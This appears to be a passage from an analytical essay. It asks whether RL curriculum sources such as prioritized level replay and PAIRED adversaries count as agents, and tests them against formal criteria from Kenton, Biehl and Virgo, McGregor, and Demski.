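One of their examples, a bandit algorithm that chooses each arm based on earlier payoffs, resembles prioritized level replay. Under the test, the choice of arm is a decision and the payoff is the goal. The algorithm can be a fixed formula, since the test requires only that its choices adapt.

In replay, the mazes correspond to the arms and the scores to the payoffs. Suppose open rooms have been scoring highly, and a researcher brings in a new student for whom corridor mazes score highly instead. As the student plays, new scores overwrite the old ones and replay shifts towards corridors. The researcher then removes the link between maze and score by drawing every score from the same random distribution, regardless of the maze. Doubling all the scores now changes nothing, because replay uses only their order. The choice of maze therefore counts as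 a decision.

Replay's goal is the score, not regret. If the true regret of some mazes rises while their scores stay the same, replay does not respond. The result could also be a false positive, because replay picks some mazes by staleness and so does not always choose the one with the highest score.

A PAIRED adversary passes this test while it is training. In the earlier toy model, it builds a larger share of corridor mazes when they earn more reward than open rooms. If every maze earns the same reward, the average update is zero, however large the reward is. By this test, the adversary's goal is to increase the estimated gap between the two students' returns.

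With a collapsed adversary, the result depends heavily on how long the experiment runs. In the toy model, an adversary that builds a corridor maze only once in 10,000 attempts needs about 111,000 updates before half of its mazes are corridor mazes. An experimenter who stopped after 10,000 updates would see almost no change and conclude that the adversary was not an agent.

With frozen weights, the adversary fails the test for agency because it builds the same distribution of mazes however they now affect the students. Kenton and colleagues conclude more generally that a training process is an agent but the policy it produces usually is not. Li and colleagues' teacher is one exception, because it can respond to the student without a weight update.

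A researcher can freeze replay too, by stopping the program from updating its scores and timestamps. The program then keeps drawing from the same list with the same probabilities.

| System | What changes in response to results | Speed | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Nothing | – | No |
| Replay with frozen scores and timestamps | Nothing | – | No |
| Replay with its scoring loop | Stored scores | From one level to the next | Yes |
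| PAIRED adversary with frozen weights | Nothing | – | No |
| PAIRED adversary with its training loop | Weights | Many updates | Yes |

Replay therefore passes where the frozen adversary fails, but this comparison includes replay's loop and leaves out the adversary's. Both sources pass with their loops and fail without them.

### Where the system ends

The boundary can also include the people who built the source. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would work as before, so it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

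Domain randomization would also pass the test if the boundary were wide enough to include its designers, who would have chosen another generator if their students had learned nothing from random mazes. The test would then mostly detect the designers' agency.

The modeller's choice of variables also affects what counts as a decision or a goal. Kenton and colleagues describe a blueprint that determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the readings instead makes it the goal.

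Even the number of agents in PAIRED is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents cannot separate agents that share a goal, so it counts a human and a robot assistant with the same payoff as one agent. It would also merge PAIRED's adversary and antagonist when both train on the regret estimate. Kenton and colleagues consider such mergers a flaw to fix, although Dennis and colleagues also treat the adversary and antagonist as a single player in their proof. A more detailed model could instead split the adversary in two. The procedure finds two agents with different goals in a common type of learning system, where one part chooses actions and another predicts their reward, and PAIRED's adversary also has a second network that predicts its reward.

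*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* generalises from cases like these. It says that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt to inputs, and it argues that whether a system meets each requirement depends on a prior choice. For example, a fixed policy is adaptive if adapting means producing different outputs for different inputs, but not if it means changing the policy itself. Similarly, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.

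This argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal proof to later work. It also leaves open which frames are better, though it suggests that predictive or explanatory power might be the criterion. Even if observers are free to choose any frame, they can use the same one for both sources. Frame-dependence therefore explains why people disagree about whether replay is an agent, but gives them no reason to rank PAIRED above replay.

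*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* sets a stricter requirement, that a system can have agency only if the way it transforms its input can change over time. A frozen adversary does not meet this requirement, because its weights always process an unfinished maze in the same way. Replay is harder to classify, because its formula never changes but its response to a new score depends on the scores it has already stored. A score of 0.5 may put a maze first today and tenth next week. PAIRED with its training loop is ambiguous in the same way, because its weights change but the algorithm that updates them is fixed.

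### Beliefs that fit the machinery

The consistency test of Biehl and Virgo leaves out the creation process altogether. The observer assigns a belief to each internal state of a machine. Suppose the machine is in state $m$, takes action $\omega(m)$, receives input $i$ and moves to state $m'$. If $\psi(m)$ is the belief assigned to state $m$, two conditions must hold:

$$\psi(m') = \text{Bayes}\big(\psi(m),\, \omega(m),\, i\big), \qquad \omega(m) = \pi^*\big(\psi(m)\big)$$

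The first requires the new belief to be the one Bayes' rule gives after the action and the input. The second requires the action to be the best one, denoted by $\pi^*$, for the current belief and the proposed goal.

The worked example is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that a hidden fact is true. From 0, one input moves the number to 0.25 and the other to about 0.67, as Bayes' rule requires under the assumed model. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher, which is the best policy for the assumed rewards. Nobody trained this machine, and a few fractions specify it completely, so a fixed formula can be an agent under this definition.

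Replay's stored numbers, a score and a timestamp for each maze, are easy to interpret as beliefs. Suppose an observer assumes that each attempt reveals a maze's value exactly, and that the value then drifts by a small random step every episode, independently of other mazes. The right belief is then a bell curve centred on the latest score, with a variance that grows in proportion to the time since the last attempt. Replay stores exactly the two numbers needed to draw that curve. Mazes don't actually drift independently, since a student that improves at one corridor maze improves at others, but Biehl and Virgo only require beliefs to be consistent, not correct.

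The condition on actions is harder for replay to meet. If the goal is to send the most valuable maze now, the best action is always to send the one with the highest score, and replay sometimes sends another. Sometimes choosing mazes by staleness might help in the long run by keeping the scores up to date, but that does not make replay's particular mix of score and staleness optimal.

A PAIRED adversary in training has the opposite difficulty. Its gradient updates only loosely resemble Bayes' rule, and the definition does not allow approximations, so reading its weights as beliefs about which mazes separate the two students does not make it an agent. An adversary with frozen weights fits the definition better. An observer can assign it a belief that the student is bad at corridors and a model in which nothing it observes is evidence about this, so Bayes' rule never changes the belief. If its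 mazes are the best ones against that imagined student, the frozen adversary counts as an agent under this definition, with an out-of-date belief, although it fails the test in *Discovering Agents*.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ignore a system's internal states and start from a complete account of how it would behave after any series of inputs. An interpretation is an imaginary environment with a success signal that the system cannot observe. The interpretation fits if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of succeeding at least once in that environment.

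Beliefs then follow Bayes' rule, but the system must also reason as if it has not yet succeeded. Suppose a source wants to send at least one maze that the student fails, and never learns the results. There is a 90% chance that the student failed the first maze, in which case only a corridor maze would defeat the student again. If the student solved the first maze, only an open room would defeat it. The source should send the open room, because its next choice matters only if the student solved the first maze.

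Every system has at least one such interpretation. For instance, if success is impossible whatever the system does, all behaviour is equally good. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a system's behaviour can be the only optimal behaviour for some interpretation if and only if the system is deterministic. To construct such an interpretation, the observer supposes that success becomes impossible as soon as the system deviates from its actual behaviour.

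Replay, PAIRED and domain randomization all become deterministic once a developer fixes the random seed and counts it as part of the program. Each then has at least one interpretation that singles out its behaviour, and usually many. If the draws remain random, none of the three has such an interpretation, because a random choice can be optimal only when all the options it might pick are equally good. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say which interpretations are better or more natural, but they suspect that limits on memory and other resources will help.

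### Selection and control

Another approach is to ask what kind of optimisation each source carries out. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds. A selection process can try any option, find out how good it is and try again, and only the final result matters. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets a single run in which every decision counts.

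The sampling method of Rutherford and colleagues is close to pure selection because trying out a level does not change the student. The same is true of new levels in robust replay. ACCEL's edits are a form of local search, which Demski also counts as selection.

The original replay rule is closer to control, because each attempt both measures a maze and changes the student, which affects the value of every later choice. Demski classifies bandit problems as control for a related reason, since each pull of an arm brings a real gain or loss as well as information.

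PAIRED combines selection and control differently. Its training algorithm searches through possible weights, which is selection. The network it produces places the walls of a maze one at a time and cannot remove them, which is control. Demski notes that people often use search to find good controllers. The generator in DEGen is even more like the missile, because it adds to the maze while the student is moving through it.

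He also quotes a stricter definition from work on mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that are themselves optimizers. It requires a system to search internally through options for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Replay has an explicit list of options and a score for each, while PAIRED's maze-building network has neither, so replay's fixed rule comes closer to the definition.

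Demski doubts that this is the only useful distinction. Plants have no explicit target and don't search, but they achieve complicated goals in complicated environments, and he considers them relatively agent-like. He also wonders whether selection and control are ways of analyzing a system rather than kinds of system, and says he is still somewhat confused about this.

### The case for a difference in kind

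A trained adversary can apply what it has learned to levels it has never built, whereas replay's score for one corridor maze doesn't affect its score for another. The adversary therefore seems to have learned something general about what defeats the student, while replay has only recorded scores for individual levels.

But rule-driven sources can also generalise. For instance, Duncun and colleagues' method predicts a language model's success on problems the model has never tried. Trained adversaries can generalise badly, as the collapsed ones did. The evidence for carry-over is mostly indirect, because experiments usually test students on unfamiliar levels rather than adversaries on unfamiliar students.

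A better argument is that the adversary's weights normally change because of what those changes achieve, while Replay's stored scores change whether or not they affect anything. Suppose a researcher lets both sources run but ignores their choices and gives the student random mazes. Replay's table still fills with accurate scores. The adversary learns nothing useful, because the training algorithm credits each reward to a maze the student never played, so the updates average out to zero.

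This affects the result of the causal test. If the model includes the stored numbers as a variable, the adversary's weights pass step 3 and replay's scores do not. Replay's formula for turning scores into choices never changes, so this more detailed model contains no decision by replay.

A perfectly rational person would fail in the same way. Someone tied to a chair still learns about the room, so a person's beliefs also change whether or not any action follows. If the person always makes the best choice given those beliefs, the rule for turning beliefs into choices never changes either. The difference between learning facts and learning what to do is real, but it does not show that only a system that learns what to do can have goals.

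### The fixed formula underneath

The main argument against a difference in kind is that PAIRED also runs on fixed formulas. Dennis and colleagues wrote the regret estimate, and PPO uses it to update the network's weights by a rule that stays the same throughout training. Replay also uses a fixed rule to turn the student's results into new scores. In both cases, designers chose what the source would favour and how it would update its stored numbers. The network differs only in degree, because it has far more of these numbers and they are harder to interpret.

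One reply is that if a fixed underlying rule ruled out goals, animals would have none. Their brains presumably also learn by rules they did not choose, and evolution settled much of what they find rewarding. Whether a system pursues a goal is a separate question from where the goal came from. If this reply is right, a fixed learning rule does not rule out goals in the adversary, but a fixed formula does not rule them out in replay either.

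Someone could still object that the lookup table described earlier would behave exactly like the trained adversary it was copied from, yet it seems absurd to say that a list wants anything. If that is right, no criterion based on behaviour alone can be enough to show that something has goals.

The objection also applies to the criteria that were meant to improve on judging by behaviour alone. A complete table has entries for histories in which mazes start to have different effects, so it adapts whenever the adversary would and passes the test in *Discovering Agents*. It can also pass the consistency test if the original source is deterministic, because its internal state is its place in the table, and an observer can assign to each place the belief that the original would have had at that point.

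Defenders of these criteria can answer that whoever filled in the table must have worked out the adversary's response to every history, and that this process may have been the agent, just as the design process is the agent in the thermostat's case. They can also argue that nobody could build such a table, so a criterion that fails only for such a table may be good enough for real systems.

A critic who is not satisfied needs a requirement about what happens inside the source. An obvious candidate is that the source must compare options against an objective it represents. This would exclude the table, but it would also exclude PAIRED's trained maze-building network and admit replay, which is a fixed rule.
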